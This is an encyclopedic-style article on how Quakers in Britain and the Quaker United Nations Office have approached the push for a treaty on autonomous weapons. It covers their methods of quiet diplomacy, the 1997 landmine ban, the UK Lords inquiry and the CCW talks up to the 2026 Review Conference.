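# Quakers in Britain and the Quaker United Nations Office on autonomous weapons

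## Who the two Quaker bodies are and how they try to influence arms control

Quakers in Britain and the Quaker United Nations Office (QUNO) are two linked religious organisations that have pressed governments to limit autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Quakers in Britain, the national church body, lobbies the UK government and Parliament. QUNO tries to influence diplomats at the United Nations from offices in Geneva and New York. Both play a small part compared with Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition of civil society groups that seeks a treaty on these weapons.

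Quakers, formally the Religious Society of Friends, trace their origins to England in 1652. They call one another Friends and set no tests of belief. In 1660 George Fox and other early Quakers addressed a declaration against war to King Charles II. Friends Journal's *Ending Outward Wars* (2026) quotes it: "We utterly deny all outward wars and strife and fightings with outward weapons". Fox and the others also wanted the declaration to distinguish them from the Fifth Monarchy Men, a Puritan group whose armed rising left about 40 people dead. Quakers call their rejection of war the peace testimony, though not all have followed it, and some fought in both world wars. From early on, the testimony also involved building peace. William Penn, the founder of Pennsylvania, proposed an international peacemaking body with rotating leadership and secret votes.

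### Quakers in Britain

Britain Yearly Meeting is the formal name of the national body. It refers both to the gathering of members that has final authority over church affairs and to the charity that employs staff to carry out its decisions. The church had 10,764 members and another 7,173 attenders in 440 local meetings, according to Britain Yearly Meeting's *Annual report* (2024). The gathering appoints trustees, who oversee the charity and its chief executive, the Recording Clerk. A standing council called Meeting for Sufferings dealt with business between gatherings until Quakers agreed in 2024 to abolish it and to meet four times a year from mid-2026.

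Staff lobby for the positions these assemblies have reached. Their work on Israel and Palestine in 2024 was typical of their methods. They met ministers and Foreign Office officials and sent a briefing to every new MP. That year they also submitted evidence to a parliamentary inquiry on climate change and security.

The money comes from members' contributions, legacies, grants, investments and the surplus from a hospitality business at Friends House, the London headquarters. Britain Yearly Meeting's *Our year in view* (2025) gives draft figures showing that it spent £10.7 million on charitable work, a quarter of it on "witness through action". That quarter, roughly £2.7 million, also covers peace education, peacebuilding and climate campaigns, so only a fraction of it can go to lobbying on weapons.

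### The Quaker United Nations Office

QUNO dates from 1948. Its standing at the UN comes through the Friends World Committee for Consultation, the global Quaker body, which holds the highest consultative status open to non-governmental organisations. Quakers in the World's *QUNO* explains that this status lets QUNO's staff, fewer than 20 people across both offices, attend meetings, make statements and respond to consultation documents.

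Each office has its own governing committee. The world committee appoints members to both, Britain Yearly Meeting appoints the others in Geneva, and the American Friends Service Committee, a US Quaker relief and peace organisation, appoints the others in New York, according to QUNO's *Annual Review 2024* (2024). Britain Yearly Meeting's formal tie to QUNO is therefore through the Geneva office, which it also helps fund. The fullest insider's account of that office is *From the inside out* (2012), a lecture by David Atwood, who ran its disarmament programme from 1995 to 2011. Atwood said that Britain Yearly Meeting then paid about 70 per cent of Geneva's core running costs, and that staff had to raise the rest along with the whole cost of their activities. That figure is now 14 years old. The New York office has an annual budget of about $750,000, according to the American Friends Service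 Committee's *Peace Needs an Ambassador, Too* (2023). The world committee could not fund either office itself, since its entire income in 2024 was £563,103, according to the Charity Commission's *Friends World Committee for Consultation* entry.

The two offices divide their work according to which UN institutions are in each city. The Security Council sits in New York, so the office there concentrates on peacebuilding and on particular conflicts, such as those in Myanmar and on the Korean peninsula. Geneva hosts the main disarmament, human rights and trade bodies, and the office there runs programmes on disarmament, human rights and refugees, climate change, and economic systems. The Geneva office also covers autonomous weapons. In 2023 its disarmament programme had one representative and one assistant, and the programme's priorities were mostly in the arms trade and human rights.

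### What an autonomous weapon is, and where states discuss it

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a person choosing that particular target. For example, an operator might launch a weapon towards a stretch of countryside with instructions to search for an hour and strike armoured vehicles. Its software compares heat and shape data from its sensors with a stored target profile, and it attacks when the two match. The operator chooses the area, the time limit and the type of object, but doesn't know which vehicle the weapon will hit, where, or who will be standing beside it. A remotely piloted drone may hold its own course and even land itself, but it is not an autonomous weapon if a pilot watches the video, decides that a particular truck is a military target and fires. Diplomats call autonomous weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and campaigners call them "killer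 robots". Campaigners want "meaningful human control" written into law, meaning that people understand, direct and answer for each use of force.

The main forum for discussing autonomous weapons has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 states parties. Its restrictions are set out in protocols, each a legally binding agreement on one kind of weapon. States held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. The group is open to all states parties, to states outside the convention and to non-governmental organisations, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. Such observers can address the meeting, usually after states have spoken, but have no part in its decisions. The group decides by consensus, so a single objecting state can block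 any decision. Positions have ranged from support for a binding treaty to opposition to any new law, and the group failed to agree on substantive conclusions in both its 2020 and 2021 rounds. Since 2024 its chair has been revising a "rolling text", the draft elements of a possible agreement. Only the states parties can decide to open negotiations on such a text, for instance at a Review Conference, a periodic high-level meeting last held in November 2026.

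### Quiet diplomacy

QUNO is a small organisation with no vote in such a forum. It can speak from the observers' seats, but it puts most of its effort into talking to delegates elsewhere. It owns or occupies a "Quaker House" in each city, and much of its work consists of inviting diplomats to lunch or dinner there.

QUNO's *Conciliation in the work of the Quaker United Nations Office* (2019) gives the most detailed description of how this works, using dinners for climate negotiators as its example. Staff first talk to negotiators one at a time about what would be worth discussing, then word the question in language that nobody uses in the negotiations. The dinner opens with something personal, such as asking each guest to describe in one sentence the fears they brought to the session. On the main question, everyone speaks once before anyone speaks twice. The hosts then reflect back what they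 have heard and open the discussion. Nobody writes a report, and staff do not tell even their own governing committee which countries came. This is stricter than the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard if they do not reveal who was there or who said it.

QUNO developed this format partly through trial and error. The guests at its first climate dinner, in June 2013, came from countries that already agreed with one another, and they asked for a wider mix. A dinner that November, with negotiators from developing countries only and a speaker from another organisation, went so badly that staff never held another like it. By June 2019 they had held 19 dinners, the last with guests from 19 countries. In its refugee work, QUNO first held lunches for groups of like-minded states, so that people could ask basic questions without losing face, and then held mixed gatherings.

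Some meetings are briefings. In December 2025, QUNO invited diplomats to Quaker House for a private session ahead of Myanmar's elections, as QUNO's *Areas of Work* page reports. Others aim to bring together specialists from different groups that seldom meet. When governments took up small arms in the late 1990s, they treated the problem largely as one of supply. QUNO began lunchtime seminars with a Geneva research institute, and these grew into the Geneva Forum, a joint platform with the UN's disarmament researchers. QUNO also ran workshops in several regions on why people want guns, which brought community organisations into a debate among arms-control officials. More recently, it has brought business and human rights experts into talks on the arms trade.

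QUNO is still not neutral. Laurel Townhead, who became director of the Geneva office in 2025, wrote in the 2019 paper that QUNO usually has a position on an issue, and that the important thing is not to hide it. But it usually does not lobby particular governments. During the talks on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international transfers of conventional weapons, QUNO supported the treaty's aim and organised debates, but left it to others to put pressure on governments.

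Privacy attracts diplomats to the dinners and seminars, but it also leaves outsiders with little to check. The earlier record suggests some caution about what such events can achieve. During the negotiation of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, QUNO and the American Friends Service Committee ran off-the-record seminars in Jordan for senior figures from Middle Eastern countries, according to Quakers in the World's *Disarmament*. Between 1996 and 2001, QUNO and the University of Bradford did much the same for talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons. The chemical treaty succeeded but the biological talks collapsed, and since the methods were so similar, the difference probably lay with the governments.

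### The landmine ban of 1997

The landmine campaign, the case QUNO describes in most detail, began inside the CCW. In 1995 states were renegotiating the convention's protocol on mines. Negotiators treated mines as a military question and sought to regulate their use, because armies found them useful. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, already a coalition of about 500 organisations, focused on the people who stepped on mines. In its view, no rule about use would be enough, because an anti-personnel mine goes off under a soldier or a child alike, often years after the fighting.

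When Atwood reached Geneva in early 1995, QUNO had had no disarmament programme for nearly two years. Colleagues advised him to leave landmines alone because so many groups were already working on them, but he went to the CCW's first Review Conference in Vienna that autumn and met the landmine campaign's leaders, who expected a weak protocol. Several governments had said privately or publicly that they wanted more, and the campaign needed somebody to bring them together and find out whether they meant it. QUNO offered its house as a meeting place. At an off-the-record meeting there in April 1996, Canada's representatives raised the idea of a conference in Ottawa later that year.

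At that conference 48 countries backed a declaration calling for a ban, and Canada challenged them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty, as the Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Ottawa Conference On Anti-Personnel Mines* recounts. 122 states signed it. Valcárcel Silvela (2024), in *Unorthodox and Historic*, describes the process as a freestanding negotiation outside any UN-run forum, so states opposed to a ban could stay away but could not stop it. QUNO then worked behind the scenes until 2004 to put the treaty into practice.

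Quakers in the World credits QUNO with helping to "reframe the issue as a humanitarian one". Atwood's claim is narrower and easier to believe. He says QUNO brought no expertise on mines, but had a trusted house and a reputation for discretion when the campaign needed both. QUNO sided openly with the victims, but the campaign was making the humanitarian argument before QUNO joined. Canada made the Ottawa proposal, and another host might have served as well as QUNO. Independent judgements of the process are more general. *Framework for a mine free world* (1999), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits a coalition of like-minded governments and organisations, and singles out the landmine campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, who shared the Nobel Peace Prize. The campaign included Atwood in its delegation to the ceremony in Oslo, which suggests that its leaders valued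 the help. Atwood also quotes a 2002 study, based on interviews around the UN in New York, that ranked Quakers and Baha'is above all other religious groups there. This is outside evidence of QUNO's general standing, but not of what the April 1996 meeting contributed.

QUNO concluded from the episode that when a UN forum is plainly inadequate, Quakers' support for the UN does not oblige them to support that forum, and they may help to build another. This conclusion is directly relevant to autonomous weapons.

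### Rules for one weapon, opposition to all war

Asking for a law that requires a person to choose every target is awkward for a pacifist church. The law would forbid a weapon that searches the countryside for an hour and chooses its own target, but it would still allow a drone pilot to fire at a truck. Quakers object to both killings, but they may seem to accept the second by supporting the law.

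Atwood met the same objection over the Arms Trade Treaty, which he expected at best to regulate a trade that Quakers would like to abolish. He acknowledged that some Friends might think the treaty merely made that trade more palatable. He answered that the work sometimes means "holding one's nose and plunging ahead", because those who stand aside have no influence on what gets agreed. He drew on Duncan Wood, an earlier director of the Geneva office, who had argued that Quakers must both preach a world without war and work out the next few political steps, without confusing the two tasks. QUNO's *Arms control, human rights, and corporate responsibility* combines them in a single sentence that supports both stricter arms control and resistance to "all war and preparations for war".

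Another reply draws on the Quaker physicist Ursula Franklin's observation that modern armies rely less on people and more on devices. Refusing to bear arms matters less when machines do more of the fighting and armies need fewer soldiers, so on this reasoning Quakers had to address the weapons themselves. Autonomous weapons are an especially strong example of this shift.

These replies justify taking part, and the landmine treaty gives them some support. UNMAS, the UN's mine clearance service, reports in *Secretary-General Campaign on Humanitarian Disarmament and Mine Action* that states have destroyed more than 55 million mines since the treaty. The replies are a weaker answer to the worry that a rule against one weapon makes the rest seem more respectable. A ban at least removes a weapon altogether, whereas a requirement of human control lets armies go on killing as long as people control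 the weapons. Atwood saw this danger and warned that staff had to keep the larger aim in view, or the art of the possible would shrink to "accepting the minimal".

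## From armed drones to autonomous weapons, up to early 2024

Quakers in Britain came to autonomous weapons through armed drones, which people control. It is a founder member of the Drone Campaign Network, which coordinates groups trying to stop the spread of military drones. On an undated campaign page, Quakers in Britain objects that drones cause high civilian casualties, that governments use them for targeted killings outside the courts, and that the people who decide to kill are half a world away. It also warns of "the possibility of autonomous weapons killing without human involvement", though the rest of the page is about drones piloted by people.

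The best-documented protests are those planned for Quaker Week, an annual week in which Friends publicise their faith. Quakers in Britain announced them in *Quakers take action against military drones*, which gives no year, but one of its dates, Monday 5 October, fits 2015. By then Royal Air Force pilots had flown armed drones in Afghanistan, Libya, Iraq and Syria. Quakers planned to worship that Monday in the garden of Friends House beside a "drone shadow", a simple art installation. Others, including young Quakers from Sheffield, were to join a demonstration at a military base under the slogan "Scones not Drones!". Quakers in Britain also worked with the network and the Afghan Peace Volunteers on Fly Kites Not Drones, teaching materials that include instructions for making a kite. The idea came from Afghan children, who love flying kites in clear skies, which also suit drones.

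Sam Walton, who managed the peace and disarmament programme, said that armed drones "cheapen human life" and that their unrestricted use undermined international law. He opposed them because they were instruments of violence, regardless of who chose the target. There is no known record of Quakers in Britain campaigning on autonomous weapons before 2024, apart from the warning on the drone page.

### Ten years of talks in Geneva

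The first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons ran from 13 to 16 May 2014. Governments had agreed only to "discuss the questions" the technology raised, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2014) notes. The campaign, a coalition formed in October 2012 and now called Stop Killer Robots, sent a delegation. After a group of governmental experts took over in 2017, the CCW became the focal point for governments' discussions of military AI, according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*.

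Other religious organisations took a visible part. The United Nations (2019) participant list for that year's expert group shows about 60 people in the campaign's delegation, including two from branches of Pax Christi, a Catholic peace movement, and three from Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation. Jody Williams, the former coordinator of the landmine campaign, attended with Human Rights Watch. The list includes nobody from either Quaker body.

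The World Council of Churches addressed the group on 6 December 2021, but Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists no Quaker body among the speakers for that session or the one before it. The council and Pax Christi also sent people to the CCW's annual meeting in November 2023, for which the United Nations (2023) listed no Quakers.

These records cover only a few meetings in ten years, and they would not show a diplomat having lunch at Quaker House. QUNO may therefore have hosted private conversations on the subject, but no known public document shows that it did.

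The talks were heading for the kind of deadlock QUNO had seen over landmines. In late 2021 the expert group's draft report proposed negotiating an instrument, to be adopted by consensus. By then 69 states wanted a binding one. The CCW's Sixth Review Conference that December ended without agreement, notably because Russia and the United States objected, as Amnesty International UK's *Geneva* reports. Supporters then put more effort into the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. In 2022, 70 states, including the UK, joined a statement there on autonomous weapons, and in October 2023 Austria and its partners tabled the Assembly's first resolution on them. In 1996 QUNO had offered its house to governments that had lost patience with the CCW, but there is no sign that it did so this time.

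### Who belonged to the campaign

An incomplete copy of *Member organisations*, the Stop Killer Robots coalition's membership list, includes two Australian Quaker bodies, one in Canberra and one in Victoria. It does not include Quakers in Britain or QUNO, but it also omits some known members, so both may still have been members.

The British branch of the coalition had 15 member organisations in about 2020, according to Amnesty International UK's *Stop Killer Robots Activism Toolkit*, which does not name them. Five organisations signed the branch's letter of 3 December 2021 to the defence and foreign secretaries on behalf of its steering committee: Drone Wars UK, the United Nations Association (UNA-UK), Amnesty International UK, the disarmament group Article 36 and the British section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. Quakers in Britain did not sign, though it could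 have been one of the other members. It is also unclear whether it signed a further appeal in October 2023, because UNA-UK's *Open Letter* describes the signatories only as human rights organisations in the UK.

Quakers in Britain had an indirect link to the steering committee. Its drone page refers readers to Drone Wars UK for information, and Chris Cole of Drone Wars UK was one of the five people who signed the 2021 letter. But this link between organisations that had worked on drones is no reason to credit Quakers with the campaign's letters.

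### QUNO's priorities in 2023

QUNO's Geneva office focused on other weapons. Florence Foster, its Peace and Disarmament Representative, and Sabrina Mignone described its programme in QUNO's 2023 booklet on arms control, human rights and corporate responsibility. The booklet gives no job title for Mignone, who may have held the programme's one assistant post.

Foster and Mignone describe QUNO's work on companies that make and sell arms. At the UN Human Rights Council, QUNO urged that resolutions on firearms and arms transfers address the root causes of armed violence and the responsibilities of business. It helped develop a UN information note on how arms companies should conduct themselves. It also held regular informal talks between diplomats and outside experts, which helped it gain access to preparations for the 2023 Arms Trade Treaty conference, whose theme was the role of industry.

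Foster and Mignone do not mention autonomous weapons, and they mention new technologies only once, when describing consultations on the New Agenda for Peace, a UN plan for dealing with current threats. QUNO secured a session there on regulating conventional weapons, a subject that Foster and Mignone say was "all too often overshadowed" by new technologies and nuclear weapons. They accept that those two subjects are urgent but complain that they take attention away from guns and other conventional arms.

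The booklet ends with an appeal for donations and lists recent achievements, so any work on autonomous weapons would have been worth including. The omission suggests that the subject was at most a minor one for the office in 2023. That was a defensible choice for a programme with two posts. Foster and Mignone say that QUNO adds most where there is a gap in governance. They had found one in the conduct of arms companies, while a large international coalition was already working on autonomous weapons. Atwood's colleagues had given him much the same reason for staying out of landmines in 1995, but he still went to Vienna.

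### The House of Lords inquiry

Outsiders had their best chance to influence British policy in January 2023, when the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber, set up a committee on AI in weapon systems. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had suggested it. The committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions (Drone Wars UK, *Proceed with caution*, 2023).

Several British campaigners contributed to the Lords inquiry. Peter Burt of Drone Wars UK submitted *Written Evidence (AIW0008)*, which cited the organisation's research on the limits of human control over highly automated weapons. Article 36 (2023) answered the committee's questions, including whether the UK should adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. Richard Moyes of Article 36 told the committee in June that the UK should join the upcoming General Assembly resolution, according to the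 group's *Lords Inquiry on AI in weapons systems*. No submission from Quakers in Britain or QUNO has been found, but the full list of evidence could still contain one.

The same is true of other British consultations on defence and AI, though there were few. In late 2021 UNA-UK reported that the Ministry of Defence, in reply to a freedom of information request, had said it had held no formal public consultation on the ethics of military AI since 2019. The government later told the Lords that defence officials do not usually consult the public at large. Quakers in Britain knew how to contribute to official inquiries, since it gave evidence to a parliamentary inquiry on climate and security in 2024.

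The committee published its report on 1 December 2023. It agreed with the Ministry of Defence's stated aim of being "ambitious, safe, responsible" but found that practice fell short. In its summary, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), the committee expressed surprise that the UK had no working definition of an autonomous weapon. The ministry had argued that a narrow definition could soon be out of date and might hinder international talks. The Lords thought a definition could avoid these problems if it did not depend on a particular technology. They proposed one for "fully" autonomous weapons that closely matches the usual meaning, and another for "partially" autonomous weapons, which have less independence in functions such as identifying and engaging targets.

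The committee saw no simple test for human control. How much control is enough depends on how complex and transparent the system is, how well its operators are trained, and where and for how long they use it. The committee still wanted human control at every stage from design to deployment, above all over selecting and attacking targets. It also called for states to agree swiftly on an international instrument prohibiting weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, but left open whether this should be a treaty or a non-binding text.

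The UK Government (2024), in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords*, refused to adopt a definition. It feared that campaigners and other governments would treat one as the starting point for a ban, which it called "a threat to UK Defence interests", particularly given Russia's war in Ukraine. It also objected that the proposed definition depends on what a system could do, so it might cover a weapon whose controls prevent it from ever acting autonomously.

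The government was more accommodating on human control. It agreed that people must remain accountable and that operators need training, and it promised "meaningful human control", the campaigners' phrase. But it said it would achieve this through "context-appropriate human involvement", allowing more autonomy for a fast air-defence system or a battle at sea than for fighting in a crowded city. Some flexibility is sensible, since a missile may arrive too quickly for a person to approve each interception. But the government set no minimum, so outsiders could not tell when there was too little human involvement.

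In January 2021 the Ministry of Defence (2021) assured the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that its weapons would "always be under human control". By December, in *The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robot's letter to Government* (2021), the campaign was objecting that ministers had replaced an earlier pledge not to develop fully autonomous weapons with a vaguer promise of appropriate human involvement. The 2022 policy ruled out weapons that attack without such involvement. In Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, members of the campaign welcomed the recognition that there was a line to draw but complained that the policy lacked detail.

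Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* is harsher about the 2024 reply. It describes the Lords' report as hardly radical and the committee's members as establishment figures, and argues that the government accepted only the recommendations that suited its existing plans. That argument is a little unfair on testing and training, where Drone Wars UK itself found things to welcome. The government did, however, reject the proposal on the definition outright.

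### Whether existing law is enough

An older argument, about whether autonomous weapons need new law, lay behind the one over definitions. The UK told a UN conference in 2015 that international humanitarian law "already provides sufficient regulation for this area", as quoted in Agora's *UK must take harder stance lethal autonomous weapons systems*. UNA-UK's *UK Government responds to calls to safeguard against the serious risks* shows that the Foreign Office still defended this view in October 2023, and the government repeated it to the Lords four months later.

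Humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain. These rules apply to every weapon. By the government's reasoning, it is already illegal to use an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with them, and legal reviews of new weapons should identify any such weapon before soldiers receive it.

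In the 2021 letter, the campaign's steering committee replied that nobody could ensure that machines targeting people would distinguish soldiers from civilians. This reply helps the government's case, because if it is true, existing law already forbids many uses of such machines and only needs to be enforced.

A stronger reply is that an officer who sends a weapon to search the countryside for an hour has to judge the likely harm to civilians without knowing where or when it will strike. The judgement becomes less reliable as the area and the time grow, and humanitarian law sets no specific limit on either. In a letter of November 2020, published in Drone Wars UK's *UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots writes to Defence Secretary* (2020), the British campaign asked for obligations to control where and for how long weapons are used and how their targets are specified. Such rules would add to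 the present law even for a government that means to obey it.

The campaign also objects on moral grounds. Its 2021 letter said that machines that target people reduce them to "objects to be sensed and killed or injured". This objection would still apply to a machine that was better than soldiers at sparing civilians, which existing law would offer no obvious reason to forbid. It is similar to Walton's complaint that drones cheapen life, although he was referring to aircraft with human pilots. In October 2023, the International Committee of the Red Cross joined the United Nations in calling for specific prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons (ICRC, 2023).

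The government's remaining argument is that hostile states will use treaties to hold back responsible countries while ignoring the rules themselves. The campaign answered in 2021 that earlier disarmament treaties had limited the spread of weapons and reduced the danger to soldiers as well as civilians. The landmine ban partly supports this, but governments that wanted to keep their mines could refuse to sign.

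This fear also weakens the claim that existing law is enough. The government expected a treaty to restrict the UK considerably, because a ban might cover weapons that it considers lawful and wants to be free to develop. A treaty would add few restrictions if existing law already prohibited the same things.

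## The treaty talks from 2024 to November 2026

The expert group in Geneva began a new three-year mandate in early 2024, while the British government was rejecting the Lords' definition. CCW states had agreed the mandate's terms in November 2023. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the group was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let governments that wanted a treaty treat the elements as a first draft of one, and let their opponents take part without accepting that any treaty would follow.

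### The rolling text

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, gathered the elements in the rolling text and revised it as states commented. He issued versions in May and December 2025 and in June 2026.

The two-tier text would prohibit some autonomous weapons, chiefly those that cannot comply with existing humanitarian law, and restrict the design and use of the rest. An army might keep a weapon that searches the countryside for an hour, for example, but only under those restrictions. States were also converging on the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This is stronger than the British government's "context-appropriate human involvement", since a person can be involved in an attack without controlling it, but it still lets the amount of control vary with the circumstances.

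In September 2025 Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring project. The 42 included France, Germany and Pakistan, but not the United States, Russia, China, India or the UK. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) put the case in writing for the CCW's annual meeting that November, accepting that the text was unfinished but calling it a "sufficient basis for negotiations". They argued that states could settle any remaining differences while negotiating. By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that took this view, including 66 parties to the CCW. Those 66 were just over half of the convention's members, which would be enough to win a vote but not to reach consensus.

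The group finished its work on 4 September 2026 and adopted a final report by consensus. Burkhalter, in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?*, reported for Swissinfo that the states had agreed on a definition of the weapons and on some basic principles. Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter for the non-governmental organisation Lex International and clearly wants a treaty, called the same report "heavily watered-down" in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Both accounts can be true, because a group that needs everyone's consent can often agree on a definition by keeping the obligations attached to it weak.

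### QUNO during the mandate

For most of this period QUNO's Geneva office was still working on the arms trade. In July 2025 it helped organise a public event on whether that trade was above international law, and its November news covered the costs of rearmament in Europe. QUNO's *Peace & Disarmament* page lists nothing on autonomous weapons between November 2022 and October 2025.

The programme also changed representatives. Florence Foster became its representative in September 2017 (QUNO, 2017), and the office advertised the post in October 2025. Her successor started in February 2026, so the post may have been vacant for some of the months when support for negotiations was growing.

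It is unclear whether QUNO attended any of the expert group's sessions under this mandate, and no record has been found of it speaking at one. The official documents for 2026 include no working paper from QUNO, although non-governmental bodies could submit them, as the Human Flag Association did. QUNO organised none of the side events listed for 2025 and 2026, while Stop Killer Robots held three in 2026. The participant list for the CCW's annual meeting in November 2025 (UNODA, 2025) includes people from Article 36, Lex International and Stop Killer Robots, but nobody from either Quaker body.

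The record for New York is similar. The General Assembly held its first consultations on autonomous weapons there on 12 and 13 May 2025, which gave states outside the CCW a chance to speak. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists more than a dozen civil society organisations among the speakers, none of them Quaker. Salisbury CND's *UNGA passes resolution on use of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) reports that on 6 November the Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a resolution on the weapons for the third year running, with 156 states in support. No known record shows QUNO's New York office working on that resolution. Its staff could have attended the consultations without speaking, but the subject was outside the office's usual work.

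### Yvette Issar's appeal

The new representative was Yvette Issar, an international humanitarian lawyer. *Yvette Issar*, a profile by the Quaker learning organisation Woodbrooke, records that she had worked for the United Nations, the Red Cross, civil society and universities in Geneva, where she also took her doctorate. She had advised QUNO as a consultant in 2025 on how to hold companies and governments accountable for the effects of arms transfers on human rights. She has also written on how humanitarian law should understand civilian harm. Her training suited the talks, since much of the argument was about what existing law requires. None of her colleagues at QUNO is publicly identified with autonomous weapons.

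In November 2026, shortly before the Review Conference, Quakers in Britain published an article by her on its website. The article is the earliest known public call by either Quaker body for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and the clearest evidence that the two worked together on such a treaty.

Issar opened *Autonomous weapons* by citing a warning from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Mirjana Spoljaric, that the world was close to "crossing a moral red line". They issued it on 25 August, three years after their first joint appeal. In the text published by the ICRC, they described that line as "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". They wanted new rules urgently, but Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) notes that they did not ask for a blanket ban. At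 the launch, Carolyne Mélanie Régimbal of the UN's disarmament office said that after more than a decade of expert talks it was time for the next stage, and that the November conference could decide whether to begin it (UN Geneva briefing, 2026).

Issar then wrote that increasingly sophisticated military technologies were having alarming humanitarian consequences in "Gaza, Iran, Sudan, Ukraine and beyond". She did not claim that weapons choosing their own targets had caused the suffering in any of these places. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, less precisely describes the drones in several of the same wars as autonomous weapons, though many drones have human pilots. Issar's statement is more accurate, but it provides weaker evidence for a treaty, because if people chose the targets, a rule requiring people to choose them would not have prevented the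 harm. The wars support her case mainly by showing how quickly armies adopt new technology.

Her definition of autonomous weapons is slightly wider than the usual one. She described them as able to select and engage targets "with limited or no human intervention", so a weapon could qualify even if a person had some part in the attack. Campaigners have reason to prefer this wording, because an operator with only a few seconds to approve a machine's choice may not be exercising much judgement. But "limited" has no obvious boundary, and governments such as the UK's have objected to definitions that might cover weapons they regard as lawful.

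Issar wanted the conference to agree on a strong basis for a treaty and set an ambitious deadline, and argued that further delay would add to the risk because the technology was moving so fast. In a body where one state can hold up a decision, opponents can avoid a treaty by agreeing to more talks. A deadline makes that harder, but it can't make a state consent once the time is up.

The article also said that public support for action was clear, and according to its title it explained how readers could help. There was little sign of pressure on the British government at the time. *Seek legally binding international rules on military AI and autonomous weapons*, a petition to Parliament that Andy Bailey started on 16 October, asked the UK to support a binding treaty. By early November it had 212 of the 10,000 signatures needed for a government response. Nothing connects the petition to Quakers.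 Its slow start is compatible with wide support for a treaty, since people can favour one without acting on it, but it suggests that ministers had little to fear from ignoring the subject.

Issar wrote that QUNO planned to attend the November meetings and, with other campaigners, urge states to agree to a treaty. This was more open advocacy than QUNO's usual practice of hosting conversations and leaving others to apply pressure. No record has come to light that confirms QUNO attended the conference or shows what it did there.

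### The Review Conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November with delegates from more than 120 states. In a video message, Guterres urged them to move towards a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to UN News' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots’* (2026). Russia blocked the agenda the same day.

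Reaching Critical Will had warned that something like this might happen. At earlier CCW meetings some states had refused to confirm the rules of procedure, insisted on meeting informally, or blocked observers from participating. Finding a delegation willing to chair the conference had also been hard. Such tactics are a particular problem for a body such as QUNO, which has no seat and depends on states to admit observers. By Friday afternoon delegates were working on the text in a closed-door meeting.

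The main proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A clear majority backed it early in the week, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Løvold gives the fullest account of how the wording changed after that.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
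| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The last change attracted the most attention, but supporters of a treaty had already made more important concessions. A protocol to the CCW is binding by definition, whereas an "instrument" could be a political declaration that no state has to obey. Without the word "protocol", the conference was no longer deciding whether to negotiate a treaty. The final round also removed the reference to prohibitions and restrictions, which had at least indicated what the instrument would contain. The difference between "negotiate" and "elaborate" is fairly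 small by comparison, since elaborating an instrument can also mean drafting it.

Løvold reports that Russia objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. That explains why the delegation would not change its position that night, but not why Moscow was opposed. Løvold holds both Russia and the United States responsible for weakening the text, but he does not give the American reasons either. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise attributes the result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

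Some of the wording discussed that week points to the older argument over whether existing law is enough. Thursday's draft would have had the new agreement mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary". A government that thinks existing law is sufficient could accept such a text and still refuse new prohibitions. This is an inference from the drafts, and either government may have had other reasons, such as wanting to keep its own weapons programmes free of limits.

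### What the new mandate allows

States now have two years to work on the instrument and are to produce a report by 2028, according to The Yeshiva World's *KILLER ROBOTS* (2026). The new mandate goes a little further than the 2024 to 2026 one, because states can now draft the instrument itself, while the experts could previously only formulate elements of it. The agreed phrase does not prevent states from including prohibitions, and a later CCW meeting could still adopt the result as a binding protocol.

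The conference did not decide what the text will say or what legal status it will have. States must agree on the text by consensus, and must reach consensus again if they want to turn it into a protocol. Any party, including Russia or the United States, could therefore take part until 2028 and then block agreement. Deen's headline calls the outcome a "dead end", which is too strong because the talks will continue. They may still fail, however, because the consensus rule that let a minority block the majority in November still applies.

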